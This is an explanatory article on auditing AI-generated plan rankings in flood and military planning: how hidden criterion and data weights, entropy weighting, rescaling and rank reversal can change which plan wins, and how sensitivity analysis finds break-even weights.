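# Auditing AI-generated plans when the ranking of options depends on hidden data weights

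## What does an AI planning tool rank, and where are its weights?

A plan recommender is a computer system that produces or receives several plans for the same problem, then ranks them or names one as the best. The problem may be how to evacuate a town in a flood, which aircraft to send on a strike, or where to place a battalion's platoons. A human reviewer must accept, reject or question the ranking before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can usually read the plans, but it is harder to see why the system ranked them in that order.

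When one plan beats the others on every criterion, the order needs little explanation. Usually, though, each plan is better on some criterion, and the order depends on how much weight each criterion gets. A reader can't tell from the ranking alone whether a commander or mayor chose those weights deliberately or they came with the data or software without anyone choosing them.

### From data to a ranking

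*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into mission analysis (working out what the problem is), development of courses of action (candidate plans), analysis of those plans by wargame or simulation, and the decision. A plan recommender does similar work in five steps. It gathers data, such as maps, sensor reports, orders and stock lists. It generates plans. It estimates what would happen under each plan, such as how many people would be clear of the water by morning and how much the plan would cost. It scores the estimates on a few criteria. Finally, it combines each plan's scores and sorts the plans.

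Weights act at two points in this sequence. A criterion weight is how much one goal, such as speed or safety, counts in a plan's total score. A data weight is how much one record, source or type of data counts in the estimates used to calculate the scores. People argue about criterion weights, but data weights tend to arise as by-products. For example, if a tool averages ten readings from one river gauge with a single reading from another, the first gauge has ten times the influence, whether or not anyone intended it. A source that is not connected to the tool has a data weight of zero.

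### Three plans for a flood

Suppose a town has to protect its people from a rising river. An AI planning tool offers three plans and scores each out of 100 on three criteria. Its documentation lists weights of 0.4 for lives protected, 0.4 for speed and 0.2 for affordability. These are declared weights, meaning someone wrote them down.

| Plan | Lives protected | Speed | Affordability | Total, declared weights | Total, equal weights |
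|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evacuate tonight | 80 | 90 | 30 | 74 | 66.7 |
| B: evacuate in stages | 90 | 50 | 60 | 68 | 66.7 |
| C: shelter in place, boats ready | 50 | 60 | 90 | 62 | 66.7 |

Plan A comes first, with a total of 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 74. If the three criteria counted equally, all three plans would tie, so the ranking here comes entirely from the weights.

Data weights can also change the ranking by changing the plans' scores, even if the criteria weights stay at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose plan A's 90 for speed came mostly from traffic records of dry nights, and giving more weight to records from earlier floods would lower it to 70. Plan A's total would then drop to 66, and plan B would lead with 68.

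### Weights in a formula

The flood tool has an explicit design in which it multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, and anyone with the documents can redo the sum. Staff officers also do such sums by hand. Marine Corps University's *6-15 Comparison Matrix* explains how a commander can use a table to compare several plans and pick one.

Written weights can still be wrong. In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria. An article in Army Chemical Review (2016) showed how easily a staff can misapply weights, using two plans that tie with 3 total points each across two criteria. Doubling the more important criterion gives totals of 4 and 5, while doubling the less important one by mistake gives 5 and 4, which reverses the order. The article added that the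 entries in such a table are largely subjective and that commanders can't rely on the table alone.

A modern version comes from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, built a program that places the platoons of a mechanized battalion at 14 locations in the path of an advancing enemy. Sixteen distinct platoons allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ placements, far too many to try. So the program simulates 256 well-spread ones and makes new placements by altering and recombining the better ones, which for ten platoons means about 4,500 simulations. It then picks the placement with the lowest value of

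X = R_end + 0.2 × (B_start − B_end) − 0.1 × (R_start − R_end)

where R is the enemy's combat value, B is one's own, and 1.0 stands for a full-strength armoured battalion. The formula covers three goals in order of priority: let little of the enemy through, lose little, destroy much. Schubert and colleagues give no derivation for the 0.2 and the 0.1.

The formula also shows how a declared weight can differ from an effective weight, which is the actual influence something has on the ranking. R_end appears twice, and the starting values are the same for every placement, so the formula reduces to 1.1 × R_end − 0.2 × B_end, as Schubert and colleagues point out, leaving two goals instead of three. With these weights, a placement that removes one more unit of the enemy's strength is preferred even if it loses up to 5.5 more units of the program's own strength. A reviewer can work out this rate from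 the formula and ask whether a battalion commander would accept it.

The data weights in the same program are harder to find. Losses in each fight come from U.S. Army tables, with interpolation where the tables have gaps. Enemy platoons follow routes from a 2003 demonstration regardless of how the battle goes. The simulation leaves out terrain and weather, so both have a data weight of zero, and adjusting the 0.2 and the 0.1 would not change that.

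### Weights in a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read documents and write a ranking directly. A user who asks for three flood plans in order of merit will get them, with reasons attached, and the model doesn't have to add up scores to produce them. How much each consideration counts depends on the text the model learned from, the wording of the prompt, and any documents that a search component retrieves and adds to the prompt. This weighting is implicit, meaning that it affects the order of the plans but nobody has written it down. Engineers also use the word "weights" for the billions of numbers inside such a model, but no single one of those numbers sets how much speed or lives count in the ranking.

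*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planner of this kind, built at the U.S. Army's research laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and includes the full prompt. The prompt contains short excerpts from military doctrine and requires each plan to be feasible, suitable, distinguishable from the others, and acceptable, which means that the plan "must balance cost and risk with advantage gained". The prompt has no number for how much cost or risk a given advantage justifies, so the balance comes from the model.

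Goecks and Waytowich scored the plans numerically in a battle scenario in the video game StarCraft II. A side gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each of its own units lost. On text input alone, COA-GPT had a higher average score than the earlier AI systems, but it also lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the other systems kept directing theirs during the battle. They may well be right, but the higher score depends on a rule that weights friendly and enemy losses equally. A commander who counted friendly losses double might have ranked the systems differently.

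The two designs can be combined, which makes auditing harder. A language model can supply the scores for an explicit formula. The reviewer can then see the formula's weights but not the implicit weighting behind the scores, so they can't tell why plan A got a 90 for speed. A model can also print a table of weights beside its ranking. The model generated that table as text, and only experiments can show whether it matches the weighting that produced the ranking.

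### Tools in use in 2026

Park and colleagues complain that military secrecy makes the maturity of real planning systems hard to judge, but some information is public. The best-known system is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, for which Palantir is the main software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and users can compare the options on time to strike, distance and fuel. The algorithm or the user must therefore apply some rule for trading off these criteria. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number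 has grown significantly since.

Maven also includes language models. A former chief technology officer of the programme said they help analysts develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled this role until the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in 2026 and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic. That flexibility can also complicate a reviewer's work, because a new model may implicitly weight options differently even if the interface stays the same.

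Newer tools come closer to producing finished options. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options within seconds, with every decision left to the commander. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, date the launch to June 2026 and add that in August the department gave its workforce ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy planning and logistics. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites a project at the U.S. commands for the Pacific and Europe, but the 36% is a vendor's figure and refers only to speed.

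An AI planning tool can weigh only the data it receives. In 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties and concluded that the main obstacle to AI support was access to data. Much of the data such a tool would need exists only at individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets the units designed themselves. A tool used before anyone fixes this will rank plans using the records of the units whose data happened to be in order.

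### What the trials measure

The most quoted evidence that AI plans are good comes from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. In DASH-2, in 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human teams, and were about as accurate. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so the method used to rank them determines which ones anyone looks at.

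TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while humans produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as a failure to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. Henley mentions a case in which a developer's single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

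DASH-3, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best of several tools were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools needed less than a minute. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The conditions favoured the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company behind the 97% had normalized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives beforehand. The human planners, mostly trained for air operations, had an hour for unfamiliar problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the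 Air Force's model of the process.

The tidying affects the data weights because the people who do it decide which figures in a spreadsheet are comparable and which sentences in a narrative become entries. The company's staff probably determined much of the data weighting by hand before timing began.

A bigger limit is that viability doesn't measure ranking. Richards and Arrington describe a viable plan as one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force, so each plan passes or fails on its own. If all three flood plans are workable, a tool that proposes them scores 100% for viability whatever order it lists them in. The 97% is therefore decent evidence that the best tool seldom proposed unworkable plans, but no evidence that it put the right plan first.

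The Air Force has continued these experiments. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week trial that brought together tools from earlier sprints. A DASH event followed in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the event examined operators' workload and a faster way of buying software.

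*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier step, mission analysis, in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Three of the paper's four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning tools. The researchers gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each a packet of ten to twelve documents, and graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 pass/fail requirements written by experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright and 33% of those that called for inference. The study did not measure how a trained staff would score.

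About six in ten failures were omissions, and a constraint missing from the brief will probably have no weight in the plans that follow. The models also made the opposite error, giving information more weight than the evidence justified. When a document openly marked a trap, such as an unconfirmed report that a careless reader would take for fact, they fell for it 35% of the time.

MA-Bench is itself a ranking with stated weights. A model earns 9 points for each critically important item it covers, 5 for each important one and 2 for each slightly important one, and it loses 5 or 9 for each wrong move. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, about three per brief, but came fifth for coverage, so heavier penalties would improve its score relative to the other models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released every verdict, so anyone can change the weights, for example by deducting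 20 points for a critical error, and see which model comes first.

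## When is a weight a priority, and when is it an accident of method?

A weight that someone wrote down can still be a bad one, and how to judge it depends on what it is for. The flood tool gives lives protected a weight of 0.4 and affordability 0.2, so it treats one point on lives as worth two points on affordability. That rate is a priority, because no measurement of the river could prove it right or wrong. It is legitimate if the mayor, who is accountable for the decision, chose it or would stand by it after seeing what it implies.

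Data weights, unlike priorities, need to be justified by accuracy. If the tool gives traffic records from earlier floods more weight than records from dry nights, its designers can check whether this predicts evacuation times better. The mayor's authority has no bearing on that, because it is a question of fact.

An artefact is a weight that comes only from the method of calculation. Nobody accountable chose it, and it doesn't make any estimate more accurate. Artefacts are easy to miss because respectable formulas produce them, and the result can look more objective than a mayor's opinion. If the mayor sees such a weight and adopts it, it becomes her priority. The reviewer therefore has to find out whether anyone accountable ever saw the weight.

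### Can data supply the priorities?

Military planners disagree about when a weight is a priority. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues that priority is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority". Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, whose staff used language models, including Claude through Maven, to help design a campaign. When a command can't achieve all its objectives, somebody has to decide which ones take precedence, and he thinks more data or a better prompt can't replace that decision. He is especially wary of plans with evenly weighted objectives, because even weights look like analysis and let a staff avoid choosing.

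His evidence comes from experience rather than an experiment. The models kept producing tidy accounts of what the command was for, but each had a flaw, usually because it ranked one of the command's roles above another. The planners finally advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Another staff might have drawn a different lesson from the same outputs. But the argument doesn't depend much on the episode, because nobody can tell from a record of what happened how much each outcome was worth.

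Data can include evidence of priorities when it records past choices. If earlier mayors repeatedly paid a certain amount to evacuate a street an hour sooner, an analyst can estimate the rate at which they traded money for time. That rate is evidence of those mayors' priorities, and the present mayor still has to decide whether to keep them.

Another approach is to compute the weights from the table of scores. Chen (2020), in *A Novel Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Model for Building Material Supplier Selection*, sets out the usual terms, in which "subjective" weights come from decision makers and "objective" weights are calculated from the table. The best-known objective method is entropy weighting. Kiratsoudis and Tsiantos, in *Strategic modeling innovations*, propose an entropy-based method for comparing courses of action in the U.S. Army's planning process, and present it as a way to quantify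 how significant each criterion is.

### Entropy weighting on the flood plans

Entropy here is a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each criterion, the method turns the plans' scores into shares of the column total, measures how even the shares are, and gives more weight to criteria with less even shares. With m plans, where x_ij is plan i's score on criterion j, the steps are

p_ij = x_ij / Σ_i x_ij

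e_j = −(1 / ln m) × Σ_i p_ij ln p_ij

w_j = (1 − e_j) / Σ_k (1 − e_k)

When all plans score the same on criterion j, the entropy e_j equals 1 and the criterion gets no weight. The affordability scores in the flood table, 30, 60 and 90, are the most uneven.

| Criterion | Shares of plans A, B, C | Entropy | 1 − entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives protected | 0.364, 0.409, 0.227 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.19 |
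| Speed | 0.450, 0.250, 0.300 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Affordability | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.59 |

With these weights, plan C ranks first with 75.9, followed by B with 63.6 and A with 52.5. This reverses the order under the declared weights and puts the plan that protects the fewest lives first. One point of affordability now counts as much as three points of lives protected. This rate is an artefact of the method because no mayor asked for it and it has no predictive value.

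Entropy weighting gives a criterion more weight when the plans differ more on it, on the reasoning that such a criterion carries more information. This is true in a sense, but a weighted sum already accounts for those differences. If the plans hardly differ on lives protected, that criterion can't do much to separate them whatever its weight, and entropy weighting then cuts the weight as well. Suppose the planners improved plan C until it scored 85 for lives protected, so that the three plans scored 80, 90 and 85. The weight on lives protected would drop from 0.19 to about 0.01 because plan C now protected more people.

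The recommended plan also depends on which version of the method the programmer picked. *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria* (Mukhametzyanov, 2021) describes a version that first rescales each criterion so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the flood table, it gives weights of about 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31, and plan A wins. Two programs could both be labeled as using objective entropy weights and still recommend different plans from the same nine numbers.

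Mukhametzyanov's example has two groups of eight options each, scored on the same five criteria. Within the first group, entropy weighting ranked option A2 ahead of A4. When he pooled the two groups, A4 ranked ahead of A2, though neither option's scores had changed. He concludes that it is a mistake to see weighting as purely technical and therefore objective. In *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) likewise find that entropy weights can misstate a criterion's importance and distort the decision, for instance when the table contains many zeros.

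Chen proposes combining the two kinds of weight, arguing that either alone often gives biased results. But in the flood example, a plain average of the declared weights and the entropy weights still puts plan C first, with 68.9 against 65.8 for B and 63.3 for A, and the mayor chose neither the averaged weights nor the entropy weights.

Entropy weighting can show where the plans on a list differ most. A staff could take that to the mayor as a reason to think hard about affordability. Kiratsoudis and Tsiantos support their model with a case study and a sensitivity analysis. A sensitivity analysis can show that a ranking is stable, but the ranking may still rest on weights that the commander would reject.

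### Weights from a commander

In a Finnish experiment, by contrast, the commander supplied the weights. *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026) describes work with two air force commanders on two simulated operations to defend airspace. Commanders usually write a short statement of intent, which staffs further down the chain interpret and turn into a plan. In the experiment, they also weighted three criteria (own aircraft surviving, enemy aircraft destroyed, missiles saved), and the weights were sent down the chain with the statement. Staff officers could then use the weights to compare 2,041 possible plans.

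One set of officers planned each operation from the text alone, and a different set planned it with the weights. The researchers simulated the results, then asked the commanders to rate from 1 to 5 how well each operation had followed their intent, without telling them which procedure had been used. Commander A gave both text-only operations a 2 and both weighted ones a 4. Commander B gave the text-only operations a 3 and a 2, and both weighted ones a 5. Virtanen and colleagues call the test exploratory. It had two commanders and different planners in each condition, so the higher scores may partly reflect better planners.

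This challenges Denzel less than it may seem to. He writes that no refinement of weighting schemes can replace setting priorities, and the Finnish commanders did set them. They used the weights to pass their decision down the chain without distortion.

But the experiment also shows how hard it is to get an exact weight from a person. Each commander stated his weights by five methods. In one, SMARTER, he only ranked the criteria, and a formula converted the ranking into fixed weights. In another, Swing, he considered how much it would be worth to go from the worst to the best level of each criterion. For the first operation, Commander B's weight on survival was 0.44 by Swing, 0.50 when he stated it directly, 0.61 by SMARTER, 0.73 by pairwise comparisons (AHP) and 0.79 by a rating method (SMART). The order of the three criteria was the same each time. Virtanen and colleagues suspect he may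 have misapplied AHP and SMART.

A spread like that can change which plan comes first when the scores are close. Suppose the mayor ranked lives first, speed second and affordability third, and the five methods gave her the same five sets of weights as Commander B. Plan A would win with the direct and SMARTER weights, and plan B with the other three. The order of her criteria would be a real priority, but the exact sizes of the weights would depend partly on the questionnaire. The Finnish staff had an easier choice in Commander B's second operation, because the same plan came first by all five methods. Whether the spread matters depends on how close the weights are to the break-even point, where two plans tie.

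It also matters who chose the weight. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) recommends that Army planners compare courses of action by how much each one reduces the main risks, and that they always give risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force. Whether mission risks should count twice or three times as much is, he writes, "completely at the planner's discretion". The weight is then the planner's choice, but it is a priority in the full sense only if the commander has seen and accepted it.

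### The case for equal weights

If precise weights are so hard to justify, one alternative is to weight every factor equally. The classic argument for this is Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. It describes a study that used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's earlier college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate psychology graduate students. Weights fitted to half the students and tested on the rest gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19, though that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students.

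Fitted weights can predict worse than equal ones because they reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes put the threshold at about 15 or 20 observations per predictor, so a flood tool that combined three sources of traffic data would need records of some 45 to 60 past evacuations before fitted weights could be expected to do better. Hardly any town has that many, so equal weights are a sensible default for such a tool. Dawes stressed that equal weighting still takes expertise, because people have to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

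All this concerns prediction, where the professors' later ratings showed which weights had done better. The mayor will have no later rating to show how much money a faster evacuation was worth. Dawes did extend equal weighting to cases without a measurable outcome, and discusses its use in choosing a bullet for the Denver police. In such a case equal weights are a value judgment like any other, and someone has to take responsibility for it. On the flood table, equal weights also don't pick a plan, since all three tie.

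### How a useless plan can change the winner

"Equal" also has no fixed meaning until someone fixes the scale. Many tools don't use raw scores. They rescale each criterion so that the worst plan on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of published indices, calls this the most common way to make different measures comparable. On the rescaled flood table, equal weights no longer produce a tie. Plan A leads with 0.58, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.42.

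With the declared weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, plan A scores 0.70 and plan B scores 0.50. Suppose someone adds a plan D that scores 50 for lives, 0 for speed and 30 for affordability. It is no better than any other plan on any criterion, and nobody would choose it.

| Plan | Lives | Speed before D | Speed after D | Affordability | Total before D | Total after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
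| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

Plan B now wins. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two plans caused by adding or removing a third. Plan D has no speed at all, so adding it stretched the speed scale and raised Plan B's speed score, which had been 0 when Plan B was the slowest on the list. Ten points of speed had been worth ten points of lives protected, but they were worth only 4.4 after Plan D was added, although the documents still listed both weights as 0.4.

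Munda and Nardo (2005) explain in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that a weight in a weighted sum can only be an exchange rate between two scales, so the same number stands for a different rate if a scale changes. In their example, a sustainability index treats one percentage point of protected species as worth 100 million euros of national income. If the index switches to income per head, its designers have to change the weight to keep the same exchange rate. People usually set weights by asking how important a criterion is, which doesn't depend on units, even though the weight in a sum does.

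Useless plans are not rare in practice. Brender, who taught the Army's planning process, writes that staffs are used to producing the plan they were told to produce "with two throwaways". He objects because serious alternatives can serve later as fallback or deception plans. Rescaling gives another reason to object, since a throwaway can determine which serious plan wins. An AI tool may produce throwaways without anyone intending it. A tool that generates 300 options for a problem, as some did in the DASH-2 experiment, will probably include a few very bad ones, and these set the bottom of each scale.

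The solution is to fix the ends of each scale before anyone sees the plans. On the original scale from 0 to 100, plan A scores 74 and plan B scores 68, no matter how many useless plans are added to the list. Someone still has to justify the chosen ends, but they no longer depend on the worst plan. A reviewer who can't see the formula can delete the obviously bad plans, run the tool again and check whether the order of the others changes.

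### Adding up ranks

The decision matrix that Army staffs fill in by hand avoids this kind of stretching because it uses ranks instead of scores. The staff ranks the plans from 1 (best) on each criterion, multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results. The plan with the lowest total wins. In whole numbers, the flood weights are 2 for lives, 2 for speed and 1 for affordability. Plan A ranks second for lives, first for speed and third for affordability, so its total is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 9. Plan B gets 10 and plan C gets 11.

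The matrix ranks the plans in the same order as the weighted scores, but it leaves out the margins. Suppose a new estimate cut plan A's score for lives, the gravest criterion, from 80 to 55. With weighted scores, A would fall to 64 points, behind B's 68. The matrix wouldn't change, because A would still rank second for lives, ahead of C's 50, and would still win.

The matrix also has its own kind of rank reversal. If someone adds a plan E that is a slightly worse copy of plan B, with 85 for lives, 40 for speed and 50 for affordability, it ranks between B and A on two criteria and pushes A down a place on each. Plan A's total rises to 12 while B's stays at 10, so B wins. Staff who wanted plan B could get it by adding a weaker version of B to the list, and every rank in the matrix would still be correct.

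Captain Schropfer, whose Army Chemical Review article showed how a misplaced weight reverses a result, also gives a rule to stop the top criterion from deciding everything by itself. The highest weight must be at least 1 less than the sum of all the others. The rule works when there are two plans. Suppose one plan wins only on the top criterion and the other wins on all the rest. If the top weight is 6 and the others add up to 6, the plans tie at 18. If the top weight is 5, the second plan wins with 16 against 17, because the lower total is better.

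The rule fails with three plans. Suppose the top weight is still 5 and the other weights still total 6. One plan ranks first on the top criterion and second on everything else, for a total of 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17. A second plan ranks third on the top criterion and first on everything else, for a total of 5 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21. The first plan wins with the lower total, although the second beats it on every criterion but one, which is the outcome the rule was supposed to prevent. Because a plan can be two ranks behind on the top criterion, the top weight would have to stay below half the sum of the others. Each extra plan lowers that limit further. Even with two plans, the top weight can't be raised much when there are few criteria. Schropfer notes that overweighting is most common with three or fewer criteria. With three equally weighted criteria, doubling one weight is enough to break his rule.

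A dominant weight may be deliberate. A commander may want one criterion to override the rest, such as a requirement that no plan leave a hospital behind. The weight is then a priority, and a rule against dominant weights would forbid it. An auditor can calculate whether one criterion decides the ranking, but only the commander knows whether that was intended.

### Declared and effective weight

Each of these artefacts opens a gap between a criterion's declared weight and its effective weight. Paruolo and colleagues propose to measure a criterion's real influence with the correlation ratio, a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. If y is the total score and x is one criterion, the ratio is

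S = V(E[y | x]) / V(y)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread, and E[y | x] is the average total among options with the same value of x. The ratio is the share of the spread in total scores that would disappear, on average, if every option had the same x. When the relation between x and y is a straight line, it equals their squared correlation.

Their example is a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two. The ratio is then 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others, so the rating mostly reflects publications. The dean might respond by rescaling all three to equal variance while keeping the weights equal. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the ratio becomes 0.66 for each of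 them and 0.23 for publications, and researchers could reasonably complain that publications count for too little.

Real rankings show similar gaps. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, rescales the ratios for the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking to add up to 100% and compares them with the published weights.

| Criterion | Declared weight | Effective weight |
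|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 17% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 24% |
| International faculty | 5% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |
| Faculty per student | 20% | 9% |

The number of faculty per student, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had less than half its declared influence, while recruiters' opinions had more than double theirs.

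Paruolo and colleagues studied six indices. In the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index, the declared weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four criteria had nearly the same ratio, between 0.78 and 0.84. Countries with long life expectancy also tend to have high incomes and good schooling, so each criterion alone ranks them in much the same order, and the weights are "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index had the largest gap. It gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a "sustainable world", but their ratios were about two thirds and a tenth, because some of the index's components tend to fall when others rise. The 2010 Human Development Index did well, with three equal weights and three nearly equal ratios.

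Changing the weights can't always give each component its declared importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would be needed. For the Sustainable Society Index, the two components that were supposed to count equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41. Four other indices could match their declared importance only if some weights were negative, which would make a country lose points for doing better.

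A designer could reply that the weights were meant as rates of exchange between criteria, as Munda and Nardo insist they are, and not as shares of influence. In that case, a criterion whose scores vary little will have little influence, and this is not an error. The reply is fair if the designer set the weights as rates, but not if the designer told the public that teaching counts for 20%.

The flood table shows another limit of the squared correlation, which is that it hides the direction of a criterion's influence. From plan A to B to C, affordability rises by 30 points at each step and the total falls by 6, so their squared correlation is exactly 1. For lives and for speed it is 0.52. Affordability therefore appears to have the greatest influence despite having the smallest declared weight, yet the least affordable plan wins. An older measure from psychometrics keeps the sign. It divides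 the covariance between the weighted criterion and the total by the variance of the total, which here gives +1 for lives, +1 for speed and −1 for affordability. Paruolo and colleagues reject this measure because a negative number can't be a share of the variance. The minus sign is still useful to a reviewer because it shows that the more affordable plans ranked lower.

Three plans are too few for either statistic to mean much. A list of several hundred, like those in DASH-2, would work better. A reviewer could calculate the correlation ratio from only the plans' scores and totals, even if the vendor kept the formula secret. The older measure also requires the criterion's weight.

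## How far can the criterion weights move before another plan wins?

A doubtful weight matters only if changing it would change the advice. If plan A came first under any weights a mayor could reasonably hold, nobody would need to settle whether speed should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.3. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing the inputs of a calculation and recording when the result changes. A reviewer can run this analysis without knowing where the weights came from, as long as the tool shows each plan's score on each criterion.

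Military planners have also proposed sensitivity analysis. *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* describes a new way to compare courses of action and includes a sensitivity analysis that staff can present to the commander.

### Break-even points

The simplest test is to move weight from one criterion to another. Plan A leads plan B by 74 to 68 under the declared weights, mostly because it is faster, while plan B protects more lives. Suppose the mayor moves some weight from speed to lives. Plan A scores 80 on lives and 90 on speed, so it loses 0.1 points for each 0.01 of weight moved. Plan B scores 90 on lives and 50 on speed, so it gains 0.4 points. The gap closes by 0.5 points for each 0.01, and plan A's 6-point lead is gone after a shift of 0.12. The weights are then 0.52 for lives, 0.28 for speed and 0.2 for the remaining criterion,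 and both plans score 72.8.

Another version changes one weight and leaves the other two in their old proportion. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks 85 retired American coal sites as homes for fusion plants, applies a formula for this to all 3,570 pairs of sites. Written for plans A and B, it is

change in weight k = (total of A − total of B) / (score of B on k − score of A on k)

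For speed this gives 6 / (50 − 90) = −0.15, so the weight falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The three weights now add up to 0.85, and dividing by that sum gives a speed weight of 0.294. If the formula gives a new weight below zero, changing that weight alone cannot reverse the order of the two plans.

| Criterion | Declared weight | Break-even weight | Relative change | Plan that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
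| Lives protected | 0.40 | 0.625 | +56% | B |
| Speed | 0.40 | 0.294 | −26% | B |
| Affordability | 0.20 | 0.333 | +67% | C |

The reviewer should ask about speed before anything else, since that weight has the least room to move.

Scores also have break-even points. If speed has a weight of 0.4, plan A loses its 6-point lead when its speed score drops by 15, from 90 to 75. An auditor would need to examine the data weights to judge whether the traffic records could be that wrong.

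A break-even point can sometimes be stated in one sentence. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) shifted the scores of its options by up to 10%, 10,000 times, and found that the leading option was generally stable. That option wins unless cost weighs more than local jobs, two measures of queueing, and customer satisfaction combined. For the flood, plan A beats plan C as long as lives and speed together weigh more than twice as much as affordability. A mayor can agree or disagree with that condition without seeing the arithmetic.

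### The smallest change that flips the order

When there are two criteria, as in the Swedish battalion program once its formula is simplified, one break-even point is enough to compare any two plans. But with three or more, the weights can shift in many directions, and the reviewer may have tested one in which only a large shift would change the ranking.

To find the weakest direction, subtract plan B's scores from plan A's. The differences are −10 on lives, +40 on speed and −30 on affordability. Plan A suffers most when weight leaves the criterion with the largest difference and goes to the one with the smallest, which here means from speed to affordability. Each unit of weight moved that way closes the gap by 70 points, so

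smallest amount of weight = lead / (largest difference − smallest difference) = 6 / 70 = 0.086

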